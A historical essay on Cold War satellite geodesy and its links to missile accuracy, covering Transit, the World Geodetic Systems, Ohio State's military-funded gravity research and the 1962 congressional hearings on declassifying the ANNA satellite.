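A satellite can connect the datums of two continents without any knowledge of gravity. Cameras on both continents photograph it at the same instant against the stars, and each photograph gives a direction. The lines of sight from two cameras at known positions cross at the satellite, which gives its position. A third camera, at an unknown position, photographs the satellite at the same moment, so it must lie on a line running back from the satellite in the direction it recorded. Repeating this with the satellite in different places gives several lines that cross at the third camera. A U.S. House hearing record from the early 1960s describes this procedure for a satellite carrying a flashing light.

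This is the method surveyors had used with magnesium flares between Norway and Denmark, with a satellite in place of the flares. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up is above the horizon everywhere within about 3,400 kilometres of the point beneath it, so it can link stations on opposite sides of an ocean. But all the cameras need clear skies at the same moment. The Army's SECOR system used radio, so it did not depend on clear skies. A ground station sent a signal to the satellite, which returned it, and the signal's phase shift gave the distance. The Defense Mapping Agency says SECOR was used from 1962 to 1970.

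The other method links stations through the satellite's orbit. Tracking stations observe the satellite, and analysts calculate its path. Another station then measures its own position relative to that path, perhaps hours later and on the far side of the world. No two stations have to observe the satellite at the same time. Because the satellite orbits the Earth's centre of mass, the positions are also relative to that point and do not depend on any national datum.

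The drawback is that analysts must predict where the satellite was when the distant station observed it. An error in the gravity model causes errors in both the satellite's predicted position and the station position calculated from it. Better gravity harmonics therefore helped missile planners by improving the calculation of the warhead's flight and by making it possible to locate points on the ground.

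### From Sputnik's radio signal to Transit

The orbital method grew out of an experiment that W. H. Guier and George Weiffenbach began at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in October 1957. They recorded Sputnik's radio signal and found that they could calculate the whole orbit from the Doppler shift during a single pass. Yionoulis (1998) recounts in *The Transit Satellite Geodesy Program* that their colleague Robert Newton later wrote that everyone else who tried had got the theory wrong. Newton was praising his own laboratory, but few others seem to have expected one recording to be enough to calculate an orbit. Guier and Weiffenbach published the theory in *Nature* in 1958.

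Frank McClure, also at the laboratory, saw that the method of calculating a satellite's orbit from a known place could be reversed, so that a listener who knew the orbit could calculate their own position. He proposed using this for navigation, and the laboratory began to build the Transit satellites for the Navy.

Transit mainly served the submarines that carried Polaris missiles. A silo's position can be surveyed in advance, but a submarine's launch position changes as it moves. Submarines navigated with inertial instruments, whose errors grow with time, so they needed an occasional outside fix. Transit provided one every two hours or less, in any weather and anywhere at sea.

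The Navy first asked for an accuracy of half a nautical mile (926 metres), with a tenth of a nautical mile (185 metres) as the eventual goal. Early fixes were wrong by up to a kilometre, or up to two kilometres if the navigator used a predicted orbit. To find the cause, the engineers calculated positions from different pairs of radio frequencies. The positions agreed to within 10 metres, so neither the radio equipment nor the ionosphere could explain errors of a kilometre. Yionoulis writes that this left geodesy, and above all the gravity model, as the source of the errors.

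In addition to the zonal harmonics that O'Keefe, King-Hele and others had already published, Transit needed the terms of the gravity field that vary with longitude. The laboratory set up 13 Doppler stations, from Greenland to Antarctica, to measure these terms, and had satellites launched at different inclinations to separate them. One full pass through the calculation estimated 500 to 600 unknowns and took about 50 hours on an IBM 7094 computer, on nights and weekends.

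In 1965 the analysts fitted all the terms to degree 8, but two satellites in polar orbits still swung back and forth along their tracks, one of them by 130 metres every 60 hours. A third satellite in a slightly different polar orbit did not. The first two were close to resonance with gravity terms that repeat 13 times around the globe, as Vanguard 3 was with terms that repeat 11 times. Once the laboratory had estimated those terms separately and refitted the rest, the navigation error fell to 99 metres.

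| Date | Gravity terms in the model | Error | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | Mainly low zonal terms | 1–2 km | Largest navigation errors |
| 1962 | Early longitude terms added | 370 m | Tracking error |
| 1963 | Longitude terms to degree 4 | 102 m | Misfit to the tracking data |
| About 1965 | To degree 8, with resonance terms | 99 m | Navigation error |
| 1967 | Nearly all to degree 12, and 33 higher ones | 25 m | Navigation error |

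The 1963 figure makes the model look more accurate than it was, because it measures only how well the model fitted the data used to derive it. The overall trend is still the clearest evidence that satellite gravity research reduced an error that affected a weapon's accuracy. The early improvement mattered most. For a missile with a CEP of one nautical mile, removing a one-kilometre launch-position error reduces the expected miss by about 250 metres, but reducing the error from 99 metres to 25 reduces the miss by less than three metres.

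Transit's gravity models came from the Navy's own satellites and tracking stations, so the laboratory did not have to wait for outsiders to publish the terms it needed. Its staff later published many of their results, including Newton's work on the odd harmonics (*Nature*, 1961) and Guier's longitude terms to degree 4 (*Nature*, 1963). In this case, the weapons programme produced open papers more than it drew on them. The papers' value for other missiles is also uncertain, because the laboratory tuned its models to Transit's height and polar orbits, as Vetter notes.

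### WGS 66, WGS 72 and WGS 84

In January 1966 a committee from the three services began work on a replacement for WGS 60. By then it had large amounts of Doppler and camera data, more gravity readings and longer survey networks. The committee took the flattening, 1/298.25, from satellites and the equatorial radius from Doppler tracking combined with astrogeodetic measurements. The International Astronomical Union had publicly adopted the same flattening two years earlier. The committee still relied on gravity readings, averaged over five-degree squares, for the detailed shape of the geoid. The services used the result, WGS 66, for about five years from 1967.

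WGS 72 was the first version based mainly on satellite data. Over three years, analysts combined all the data in one large least-squares calculation to find the positions and gravity terms that together best fit the observations. The main source was Doppler tracking by the Navy's stations and cooperating civilian ones. The analysts also used SECOR distances, photographs from a worldwide camera network and the Smithsonian's Baker-Nunn cameras, and a few laser measurements.

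They also divided the Earth into 410 blocks, each about 1,100 kilometres across, and assigned each an average gravity value. More than half of the blocks had too few readings, so they estimated those values from the geology. To keep the scale of the network accurate, they used eight long survey lines, measured on the ground with instruments that time a beam of light. Much of this data came from outside the Defense Department, but the Defense Mapping Agency does not say how much each source changed the results.

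By 1983 the agency had positions from Doppler tracking for more than a thousand stations, compared with about a hundred for WGS 72. It also had radar measurements of the height of NASA's GEOS-3 and Seasat satellites above the sea. Subtracting this height from the satellite's known height above the ellipsoid, and allowing for tides and currents, gives the height of the geoid directly. The oceans had been the main gap in geodesy before 1957, but were now among the best-measured parts of the globe. WGS 84 used both kinds of data, and its gravity model extended to degree 180.

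The department did not publish a single measure of accuracy for all four systems, so the last column of the table below gives the closest available measure for each. Because these measures differ, they show only roughly how much accuracy improved.

| System | Satellite data | Flattening | Equatorial radius compared with WGS 84 | Guide to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGS 60 | One flattening value | 1/298.3 | +28 m | 73 m for the Hiran link to Europe |
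| WGS 66 | Doppler, cameras, SECOR | 1/298.25 | +8 m | 25–99 m for Transit fixes |
| WGS 72 | Mainly Doppler, with cameras, SECOR and lasers | 1/298.26 | −2 m | 5–10 m for Transit tracking in the late 1970s |
| WGS 84 | Doppler, lasers, radar altimetry, GPS | 1/298.257 | – | 1–2 m in 1987 |

An ellipsoid whose radius is 28 metres too large stretches a distance of 10,000 kilometres by about 44 metres. The flattening hardly changed after 1960, and the differences between the four values shift the poles by less than 4 metres. The satellite result that had attracted so much attention in 1958 was settled by the time of the first WGS. Later versions improved because of better positions and finer gravity terms.

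GPS, which succeeded Transit, uses WGS 84, a system its managers have repeatedly refined. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a later successor to the Defense Mapping Agency, puts the accuracy of WGS 84 at 10 centimetres from 1994 and 1 centimetre from 2012. The agency began using a newer version, G2296, in its orbit products on 7 January 2024 (Tollefson, *WGS 84 (G2296) TRF*, 2024), and GPS had fully adopted it by 4 March (The American Surveyor, *Updated WGS 84 Reference Frame Available to Worldwide Users of GPS*, 2024). The agency aligns WGS 84 to the International Terrestrial Reference Frame, which civilian geodesists from many countries maintain openly. Cloud wrote in 2000 that the civilian frame was already more accurate, because scientists need it to measure the drift of continents.

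### Captured surveys and secret photographs

To locate targets in countries that surveyors could not enter, American planners needed survey data as well as a world coordinate system. They started with what Floyd Hough's team had brought back from Germany. On 17 April 1945 the team found the German Army's geodetic archives in a remote warehouse at Saalfeld. The archives included first-order surveys that German forces had made deep inside the Soviet Union, and lines of survey points across Siberia from the early twentieth century, when German geodesists worked under contract on possible routes for the Trans-Siberian Railway.

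Cloud describes these lines as the primitive skeleton of the network that the United States later needed to locate targets across Eurasia. The Army made public some of the maps and equipment that Hough's team had captured, but kept the Saalfeld discovery secret for about half a century. The old surveys were limited because they used old datums and covered corridors and battlefields rather than what the Soviet Union had built since.

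Military coordinate systems also drew on reconnaissance photographs. CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite programme, returned film from 1960 to 1972. According to the CIA's *Corona Between the Sun and the Earth*, it took over 800,000 images, each typically covering an area 10 miles by 120, and a sister programme called ARGON took photographs specifically for mapping.

CORONA's pictures were sharp but hard to measure. The camera exposed its film through a narrow slit as the lens swept from side to side, so the scale changed towards the edges, and the satellite moved during each sweep. Equal squares on the ground came out as curved, unequal shapes on the film. Engineers eventually put a second camera on the same satellite, which took blurrier but geometrically reliable pictures. Analysts could match the two images, correct the sharp one, and fit it to ground points with known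 coordinates.

Cloud argues that CORONA and WGS 72 depended on each other. The photographs contributed to the data behind WGS 72, and analysts used WGS 72 to fix the positions of the targets they saw. The Defense Mapping Agency did not list CORONA among the sources of WGS 72 in 1983, but the government kept the programme secret until 1995, so the omission proves little. The US Geological Survey has pointed out that Cloud wrote before the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office released many of the relevant documents. Its comment concerns his work on civilian uses of the photographs, but it is a reason for some caution about the rest of his work.

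However much CORONA contributed to this part of the targeting problem, published satellite geodesy helped little, and only indirectly, through the orbit calculations and the common datum.

### MacKenzie, Cloud and the two halves of accuracy

The best-known history of the subject is Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which won the Fleck Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) describes it as an account of how guided nuclear missiles developed and of the political support that made them possible. MacKenzie explains accuracy mainly through inertial guidance instruments and the institutions behind them, especially the Draper Laboratory at MIT. Cloud calls the analysis meticulous but objects that it leaves geodesy, "the other half of the story", unexamined.

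The two historians are mostly answering different questions, and Cloud does not claim that MacKenzie got the instruments wrong. The word "half" is debatable, because in the 1950s, when missiles missed by miles, geodesy was far less than half of the problem.

By 1983, however, the best Minuteman III had a CEP of about 185 metres. If geodetic errors had stayed at 1,000 feet (about 300 metres), a level the CIA considered plausible for Soviet planners in 1957, the expected miss would have been about 350 metres, too far to destroy a silo with the half-megaton warhead that Bunn and Tsipis describe. The guidance instruments would have lost much of their military value. Better guidance came first and removed far more error, but a force meant to attack silos also needed better geodesy.

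Guidance and geodesy also overlapped in Transit. Polaris submarines used it to correct their inertial navigation systems. Its engineers had the most trouble with the Earth's gravity, and they improved Transit largely by doing geodesy.

### How much came from open papers

Published results probably entered the American system in 1960 through its value for the flattening. The evidence is all circumstantial, but the value matches the published one, the papers were easy to obtain, and the Defense Mapping Agency says the number came from the drift of an orbital node. The effect on the inaccurate missiles of the time was slight, and neither the agency nor Vetter says which constants the targeting staffs loaded into a missile.

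In the following years, military tracking produced the most useful findings. The Navy would have needed Transit even without Vanguard 1, and its own stations would soon have measured J2 and J3 far better than Minitrack could. This suggests that the open papers of 1958 and 1959 gave missile planners a head start of perhaps a year or two.

However, military work was never far ahead of unclassified work. The Applied Physics Laboratory had a gravity model complete to degree 8 in 1963, according to Vetter, or in 1965, according to Yionoulis. Vetter dates the first unclassified model of that kind to 1966, when the Smithsonian published one based only on its Baker-Nunn photographs. It located the camera stations to within about 15 metres, while Transit's navigation error was falling from 99 metres towards 25. These figures measure different things, but the civilian work was clearly less than a decade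 behind the Navy's.

WGS 72 and WGS 84 then combined military and civilian data so thoroughly that nobody can say how much of their accuracy came from each. NASA's sea-surface measurements contributed to WGS 84, and by the 1980s missiles were accurate enough for errors of a few tens of metres to matter. If open satellite research noticeably improved any missile's accuracy, it was more likely through this later work than through the celebrated discoveries of 1958 and 1959.

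The Soviet side is harder to judge. A Soviet planner could take J3 from *Science* in 1959, the elliptical equator from American journals by 1962 and the Smithsonian's full model in 1966. The flattening on Soviet maps needed almost no correction. The Defense Department kept the finer gravity terms, those above degree 12 in WGS 72 and above degree 41 in WGS 84, secret until late 1993. This secrecy withheld fairly little about the middle of a missile's flight, because at a height of 1,000 kilometres a term of degree 13 has only about 15 per cent of its surface strength and one of degree 42 has almost vanished. The secret terms mattered mainly near the ground, during launch and re-entry, and Soviet planners could rely on their own surveys for the launch.

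Soviet planners had access to the most useful published gravity terms within a few years of their discovery, and using them would have been sensible. The Soviet Union also had its own satellites, tracking stations and analysts, who could have derived the same terms. A historian would need Soviet targeting records to show that a Western paper improved a Soviet missile, but Cloud and Vetter both wrote about American institutions.

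## Open research under military contracts

The armed forces paid for much of the geodesy done at American universities in the 1950s, and the universities published a good deal of it. Readers of a published paper cannot always tell why its sponsor paid for the work.

In open research, scientists publish their results and don't hide the purpose of the work. Anyone with access to a library could read the 1959 papers on Vanguard 1 and repeat the calculations. *Geodesy for the Layman*, which the Air Force first published in 1959, was also open. Richard Burkard, a graduate of Ohio State University, wrote it for beginners. At the start of a later edition, the Defense Mapping Agency states that it supplies maps and positions for weapon systems. In classified research, outsiders see neither the results nor the purpose. Much of Irene Fischer's work at the Army Map Service was classified at the time,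 according to *Invention & Technology*. Scientists can also publish real results but leave out the military purpose, often giving readers no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Research can have a military use without having a military purpose. The figure for the Earth's flattening from the Sputnik 2 and Vanguard 1 analyses was useful to missile planners, whatever the analysts had in mind. Purpose becomes an issue when a sponsor wants a result for a particular reason and the scientists agree not to mention it. That happened at Ohio State, where one laboratory did open work, classified work and work with an undisclosed military purpose for the same sponsor.

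### George Harding's laboratory

Around 1937 George Harding and two other professors of civil engineering proposed an international institute for geodesy and map-making at Ohio State, but the university turned them down. During the war Harding ran the Army engineers' foreign map section and later served as map officer with the First Army for the invasion of Normandy. He came home with excellent contacts in military intelligence, and in 1947 the university founded what became the Mapping and Charting Research Laboratory. Cloud found that the laboratory's first contract, with the Army Air Forces, was for better surveying and mapping techniques and was classified Secret.

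The university also benefited from these contracts, which brought in more than $1.2 million in five years, including over $320,000 in overhead for its research foundation. By May 1959 the laboratory had issued 248 technical reports, some public and some highly classified. Someone has carefully cut one report's entry out of the surviving list.

Some of this work was secret. Nicolai Bobrovnikoff, a Russian émigré who taught astrophysics at the university, spent years appraising Soviet maps and survey data. His contract was unclassified at first, but the sponsor classified it Secret on 1 March 1948. Harding wrote that the results went to the Air Force, the Army Map Service and the CIA.

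Wallace Brode, a chemist who had worked at Ohio State on infrared filters for reconnaissance, described another arrangement in a letter of July 1946. He complained that the Army's contract officers interfered too much in researchers' work but worried too little about what published results might reveal. He preferred the Navy's research office, which funded particular scientists, let them design their own research and agreed with them on private ways to pass the results to the military. The university's research foundation would sign the contract without learning the conclusions. Brode soon became the CIA's first director of scientific intelligence, with a post at the National Bureau of Standards as cover. Nothing in the records shows that he and Harding ever discussed the idea, but Cloud thinks the letter accurately describes how Harding's laboratory came to operate.

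### The gravity contract of 1951–1953

In 1950 Harding invited Weikko Heiskanen, a Finn and one of the best-known geodesists in the world, to spend a sabbatical in Columbus. Heiskanen wanted to calculate the geoid for the whole Earth from gravity readings and then fit every country's datum to it. No university could pay for that, so he and Harding decided to ask the Air Force.

In 1951 they proposed assembling the world's gravity data and asked for $150,000 a year for three years. The readings would come from governments, scientific institutes, oil and mineral companies and intelligence agencies, and Navy submarines on practice cruises could fill the gaps at sea. They promised a single datum for all the world's surveys, better baselines for measuring distances in astronomy, and new knowledge of the Earth's crust. They also promised a more direct way to calculate the distance and direction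 between distant points, which some long-range missiles needed for navigation. One of the laboratory reports behind the proposal, from 1950, was about firing missiles without first putting the world's geodetic data on one datum.

The scientists promoted the project's military value to their sponsor. Their proposal includes a dry aside about the Office of Naval Research, which was already paying for gravity surveys. They wrote that it would be presumptuous to state the Navy's motives too firmly, but that one might suspect the office had "glimpsed something of possible military value".

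The Air Force Cambridge Research Center offered less money for a narrower project. It wanted the contract to have Eurasia in its title and to be classified Confidential, the lowest of the three main American classification levels. The laboratory would collect gravity data from all available sources, especially for Eurasia, and find the best way to use the data to calculate geoid heights and deflections of the vertical. It would then map the deflections in Eurasia east of a line through Leningrad, Moscow and Stalingrad.

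Most of the Soviet Union lies east of that line, including the Urals and Siberia. The Air Force may have chosen the line because it roughly follows the furthest advance of the German army, and so the eastern limit of most of the wartime surveys that Floyd Hough's team had captured. The deflections mattered because a plumb line leaning by five seconds of arc would put an old Russian position taken from star sights about 150 metres out. American surveyors could not go there to check, but with enough gravity data they could calculate the lean in Ohio.

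Paul Pepper, the laboratory's research coordinator, objected to the budget in his reply of 2 November 1951. The laboratory would start with Eurasia only if it could expect the Air Force to pay for work on the rest of the world later.

Pepper objected to secrecy in a letter of 12 December 1952, more than a year later. He asked the Air Force to take Eurasia and the line through the three cities out of the contract. He also suggested that reports covering a wide area in general terms be unclassified, even if they incidentally included some data on high-priority regions, and that only reports singling out those regions be Confidential. He argued that the project needed help from many foreigners, who would not give enough of it to a highly classified project, so the Air Force would do better with an unclassified one.

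The Air Force agreed. A supplement of 17 March 1953 added $60,000 to the first year's money and changed the description of the work.

| | The Air Force's first version | The version of March 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gravity data | From all sources, with a special effort for Eurasia | From all sources, with a special effort for areas that the contracting officer designates |
| Mapping deflections of the vertical | In Eurasia east of the line Leningrad–Moscow–Stalingrad | By area, in the order of priority that the project officer sets |
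| Classification | The whole contract Confidential | On Pepper's rule, only reports that single out priority regions |

### What the new wording concealed

The work had hardly changed. Cloud points out that the two sides never disagreed about what the laboratory should do, only about how to disguise it. The scientists got more money, kept their foreign colleagues and could publish. Heiskanen's plan for the whole Earth was revived. The Air Force got foreign data that it probably could not have obtained under its own name, and a more flexible contract that let an officer change the priority areas without rewriting anything.

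The rewording did not hide the gravity readings. Under Pepper's rule, a general report could print data from the far side of the line, and a Soviet reader could look them up in it. Only the Air Force's interest in particular places, and any report organised around those places, stayed secret.

A foreign institute that sent its readings to Columbus could easily have learned that the American military paid for a lot of geodesy. Soviet officials knew it, and gave it as a reason for withholding their own Arctic gravity data. But the new contract did not show which areas the officers had put first, or that the readings might go into Confidential reports about those areas. Nor would contributors have seen Pepper's letter, which describes the project's openness as partly a means of getting foreigners to contribute. That seems the most serious omission, because the arrangement relied on scientists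 taking the lack of classification as a sign of an ordinary civilian project. It is unclear how many did, because Cloud quotes the laboratory's letters to the Air Force but not its letters to institutes abroad. Some of the Europeans who worked in Columbus may have understood the arrangement.

The usefulness of a contributor's data to the Air Force depended on where the readings were taken, because nearby readings have the most effect on a calculated deflection. A survey of Brazil would hardly change the calculated plumb line at a town in the Urals. Readings from Finland or Iran could matter much more for places near the Soviet border, and the Finnish and Iranian governments had more reason to worry about being seen to supply them.

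The gravity programme was therefore mostly published research whose purpose was undisclosed, though a smaller part was classified. Cloud calls the world gravity project "classified surreptitiously", which fits the special reports on priority regions better than the general reports.

### The scientists' side

The same letters can be read more generously. Geodesists cannot do their work inside one country, and they had organised across borders long before the Air Force existed. In 1861 Johann Jacob Baeyer, a Prussian general, wrote a memorandum that led to a joint survey of central Europe and later to the International Association of Geodesy. Mapping as Process' *Modern Histories of Geodesy and Surveying* describes geodesists as a community too specialised for any single nation to sustain. Cloud, who does not defend the Ohio State contracts, calls geodesy central to military science but not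 a militarised science, and thinks that before the Cold War every country gained more than it lost by sharing data.

Seen this way, Pepper was simply informing the Air Force that Heiskanen's method would not work without readings from everywhere, which a secret project would not get. Heiskanen had directed an international institute in the field since 1936, so his interest in a world geoid was hardly a front for American targeting. The Air Force, if anyone, had distorted the project with its line through three Soviet cities, and the rewording brought it back close to what the scientists had first proposed.

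The work also brought scientific gains. Three of the graduate students who came to Columbus in these years, Urho Uotila, Richard Rapp and Ivan Mueller, later chaired the department. Scientists still use many of the reports Rapp wrote there, according to Ohio State University's *Richard H. Rapp, 1937–2020, a Revered Geodesist*, and the university keeps the report series available to anyone.

Most of this is persuasive, and it fits Pepper's letter as well as the suspicious reading does. He cites both the need for foreign colleagues and the Air Force's interests in the same argument, and there is no reason to think he was insincere about either. But the need for world data explains why the readings had to be open, not why the contributors should not know what the sponsor wanted the readings for. The obvious explanation for keeping this from them is that some would have refused to contribute.

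### The "shuttered box"

In 1999, Cloud and the geographer Keith Clarke named this kind of arrangement the "shuttered box", a variation on the "black box", the usual metaphor for a device whose inner workings nobody needs to look at. The box is the set of rules and habits that keeps classified work apart from open work. Its shutters open now and then to let people, money, ideas and equipment pass between the two, then close again.

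Cloud's best example is the 1972 doctoral dissertation of Alfred Devereaux, an Army major studying at Ohio State, which examined whether surveyors could map with a "hypothetical" pair of cameras. Cloud recognised them as a simplified version of the two cameras on the last CORONA spy satellites. Anyone who visited the university library could read how to use the cameras, but the fact that they had flown stayed secret until CORONA became public in 1995.

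People moved between open and secret research more often than documents did. Frederick Doyle taught photogrammetry, the science of measuring from photographs, at Ohio State. He resigned early in 1960 after falling out with Heiskanen and within a month was working on reconnaissance images for a private company. The next year he became chief scientist of Autometric, which was revealed decades later to have been a CIA contractor for CORONA's mapping cameras. The Air Force's chart centre in St Louis was also sending staff to Columbus for intensive courses. They took no degree and then returned to the centre or moved to other agencies, some of them secret. The number of graduate students in the geodesy courses doubled between 1957 and 1958 and doubled again in 1959.

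Open work also used secret material. The US Geological Survey, a civilian agency, worked with images from CORONA and its successor HEXAGON in the 1960s and 1970s, as USGS's *The U.S. Geological Survey, the U.S. Department of Defense* recounts from declassified papers. Cloud remarks that a finished public map could hide its secret source very well.

He also explains why this traffic was so common in the earth sciences. A government can protect a weapon by classifying the data that would reveal how it works, and few people outside will miss them. But gravity readings and maps have many other uses, and a harmless one may become sensitive when combined with other information. In 1953 Paige Truesdell of the Navy's Photographic Interpretation Center had to report to a professional society on unclassified military studies of terrain. He said his colleagues knew of none, but then described open work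 on the surface of Antarctica and on recognising vegetation from the air, and spent three pages on his own research into spotting crop disease with infrared film. The people who did these studies were doing closely related classified work with the same equipment.

The shutter metaphor is a useful description, but Cloud goes further and claims that fundamental progress in the Cold War sciences depended on such shutters. His evidence comes mainly from one university and from aerial and satellite photography. The first discoveries of satellite geodesy do not fit this claim well. Emil Buchar measured the drift of Sputnik 2 from 33 sightings and some published orbital data, none of which came through a shutter.

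The arrangement also had drawbacks for Ohio State. In 1972 the geodesy department had 55 graduate students, and the armed services, the Defense Department or foreign governments had sent most of them. The department expected enrolment to fall, and it did. Its bargaining position had also weakened by then. In 1952 professors could tell the Air Force how to classify its own project and get their way. Within a decade the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were setting the terms with much less civilian influence, as NASA's scientists found in their argument over the ANNA satellite.

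Deborah Jean Warner of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History wrote about the same period in *Political Geodesy* (2002), a study of the Army, the Air Force and the World Geodetic System of 1960. Cloud cites her when he calls the system arguably one of the most important American intellectual achievements of the Cold War. Warner was Cloud's adviser during a fellowship at the museum, so their accounts are not independent.

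### O'Keefe's move from the Army to NASA

John O'Keefe, who led the analysis of Vanguard 1, began his career in military mapping. The armed forces rejected him in the Second World War because of a physical disability, according to Physics Today's *John Aloysius O'Keefe*, so he joined the Army Corps of Engineers as a civilian and worked on maps. In 1945 he became head of the Army Map Service's research and analysis branch. Irene Fischer joined that branch in 1952, and the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2011) name O'Keefe as her first mentor there.

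He held the post for 13 years and left for NASA in 1958. Vanguard 1 was launched in March of that year, and Ann Eckels noticed the irregularity in its motion that summer. NASA did not open until 1 October, so O'Keefe was probably still working for the Army when the first evidence of the pear-shaped term appeared. He had been at NASA for less than five months when *Science* published the paper in February 1959. According to the obituary, he went to the newly formed Goddard Space Flight Center as assistant chief of its theoretical division. NASA gave the centre that name only in May 1959, so he must have started under some earlier arrangement.

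Some of O'Keefe's open research had a military use, and he knew what the Army needed from geodesy as well as anybody did. His former colleagues were building the Army's share of the World Geodetic System while he was publishing the numbers. But his research had a different aim from the Ohio State contract. He and his co-authors used the pear-shaped term to argue about the strength of the Earth's mantle, which was no use to a missile planner, and there is no sign that the Army chose the problem or held back part of the answer.

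### The coordinates of Malvern and Nice

Astronomers at Malvern in England and Nice in France had satellite-tracking cameras, and geodesists could calculate the cameras' positions from the photographs. When scientists published exact coordinates for the two sites in the 1960s, some European authorities, including military ones, were shocked, because governments had long kept such positions secret.

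Most Western countries sold large-scale maps on which anyone could find Malvern or Nice, but those maps used national datums. Even in the 1960s, the survey institutes of two neighbouring countries could give positions for the same radar antenna that differed by more than either institute's margin of error. A missile planner needed accurate positions in a frame that both countries shared, and these were much rarer, which helps explain the shock. Previously, anyone who wanted to tie one country's survey to another's had to go through the national survey institutes, which often had close links to the military and could refuse to release the result. Astronomers with suitable cameras could now make the link themselves by photographing the satellite as it passed over both countries, which they could do without permission.

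## The dispute over classifying the ANNA satellite

Once astronomers could tie two countries' surveys together by photographing a satellite, the American government had to decide whether to share a satellite built for that purpose. ANNA, a geodetic satellite, was named after its intended partners, the Army, the Navy, NASA and the Air Force. Its planners first meant it to be open to scientists everywhere. In 1960 the Defense Department classified it and NASA stayed out of the project, but in April 1962 the department reversed that decision. A congressional subcommittee then spent three days asking why. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Project ANNA* (1962), a defence official argues explicitly for releasing research that he agreed had a military use.

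### From an open plan to a secret one

In December 1957 a group of American geodesists formed a committee on the uses of satellites, and in September 1958 it recommended a geodetic satellite to the agency that was about to become NASA. NASA included one in the budget it presented to Congress in April 1959. The satellite was to be small and heavy, with a flashing lamp that distant cameras could photograph at the same instant. The Vanguard satellites had been too light to carry such a lamp. NASA wrote specifications, invited proposals and drew up an operating plan meant to suit military, civilian and foreign geodesists.

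In mid-1960 the Defense Department recommended classifying the data. The question went to a panel of four NASA and four Defense members, chaired by Homer Newell, who later directed NASA's Office of Space Sciences. Newell told the subcommittee that the NASA scientists had not thought the secrecy completely justified, but had agreed not to press the matter because they felt unable to judge the military case. The panel confirmed the recommendation in August. NASA cancelled its own satellite because of its charter for the peaceful exploration of space, and handed over its work on the lamp.

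On 26 September 1960 the board that coordinated the two agencies' space programmes agreed on five points:

- NASA would drop its proposed flashing-light satellite.
- The Defense Department would give NASA precise orbital data on a classified basis.
- NASA would not have to use its own stations to collect these data.
- NASA would analyse the data to get unclassified scientific results on such things as the Earth's shape, size and tides.
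- NASA would publish these results in the open scientific literature.

The agreement separated data from results. This was an odd distinction if the aim was to keep useful numbers from missile planners, who need the gravity terms more than the tracking data used to calculate them. Gravity terms describe the Earth's shape, so NASA could apparently have published them. Other scientists would have had the numbers but could not have recalculated them from the observations. The five points also did not specify who would decide whether a result counted as scientific, and did not mention the positions of the tracking stations.

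Nobody had to put the arrangement into practice, because the Defense Department lifted the classification on 27 April 1962, thirteen days before the first attempt to launch ANNA. The secrecy had therefore covered a plan and its hardware but no observations.

NASA never formally joined the project, but its staff helped draft the programme plan in August 1960 and went on advising the working groups informally. Lieutenant Commander Mark Macomber, the naval officer in charge of ANNA, told the subcommittee that the planners had put the second N in the name in the hope that NASA would join.

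The subcommittee's chairman, Joseph Karth of Minnesota, asked several times who had originally decided to classify ANNA, but no witness could name anyone. Macomber did not know. Harold Brown, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, had taken office after the decision. He explained that the department's projects are "born classified" and stay so until somebody acts, and he supposed that some military people had been worried. Newell said his panel had only reviewed the question. The NASA scientists who doubted the need for secrecy had deferred to the military's judgement.

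### Three instruments and a failed launch

Each of the three armed services was responsible for one of ANNA's measuring systems. NASA had no instrument of its own on board.

| Instrument | Service | What it measured | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOR radio transponder | Army | Distance from the ground station | 10–30 m |
| Flashing lamp | Air Force | Direction against the stars | 10–30 m |
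| Doppler transmitters | Navy | Speed towards or away from the station | 15–50 m |

The lamp gave five flashes, 5.6 seconds apart, about twenty times a day. A clock on the satellite timed them, so a foreign observatory could take part without buying an expensive clock. The systems had different weaknesses. When the satellite was overhead, it was moving neither towards nor away from the station, so the Doppler reading was of little use, but the camera worked best because the air bent the light least. The team planned to spend the first three months comparing the systems with one another and with ground surveys. Macomber expected the systems to fix positions to within 100 feet (30 metres) relative to the Earth's centre. He put the existing error at 500 to 1,000 feet, and warned that it could be larger because so much of the world had no data.

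The launch on 10 May 1962, four days before the hearings opened, failed when the rocket's second stage did not ignite, apparently because a relay did not close, and the satellite was lost. The backup satellite, ANNA 1B, reached orbit on 31 October. Air Force teams photographed its flashes and measured distances between stations about 1,000 kilometres apart to better than 10 metres, as Newell later reported in *Deepening Perspective*, a chapter of his history of space science.

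### Brown's test for secrecy

Karth reasoned that if the Defense Department had declassified ANNA, the project must be scientific rather than military and perhaps belonged to NASA. Brown, a nuclear physicist, found that distinction very hard to make. He said that many scientific programmes have military applications and that the department would use ANNA's results. He thought ANNA had military significance, but did not think this was enough to make it secret.

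His test was whether release would give a potential enemy an "appreciable improvement of his ability to conduct military operations" against the United States, and he concluded that for ANNA it would not. Because the test compares what an enemy could do with and without the information, a result that is valuable to a missile force can still pass if the enemy already has something nearly as good or has no weapon accurate enough to benefit.

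Brown argued that the enemy already had data nearly as good as ANNA's, because a lot of geodetic information was unclassified and, by its producers' own estimates, probably accurate enough for almost all military purposes. The Secretary of Defense did not think that ANNA's improvements would change the military situation much. Brown added that this had become completely clear only recently, which would explain why the department reached a different answer in 1962 than in 1960. Newton and Izsak had indeed published the elliptical shape of the equator in the meantime.

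Other testimony at the hearings was mixed on the quality of the open data. By Macomber's figures, ANNA would reduce errors by a factor of five to ten. But Fred Whipple, the director of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, reported that his group had already used about 2,000 photographs of ordinary satellites to locate its twelve Baker-Nunn cameras to about 20 metres in each coordinate, or roughly 100 feet overall. If Whipple was right, civilians had nearly matched ANNA's target before it flew. But his figure measured only how well the observations agreed with one another, and it applied to only twelve points. Brown's claim was therefore plausible, but it rested partly on accuracies that nobody had yet checked independently.

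He also argued that a satellite's orbit can't be kept secret. George Miller, the chairman of the full committee, asked whether Americans had obtained gravity data from Sputnik 2. Brown replied that they had, and that this was an argument against classification because "you can find out some of this data from somebody else's satellite". Emil Buchar had shown this in Prague using 33 sightings.

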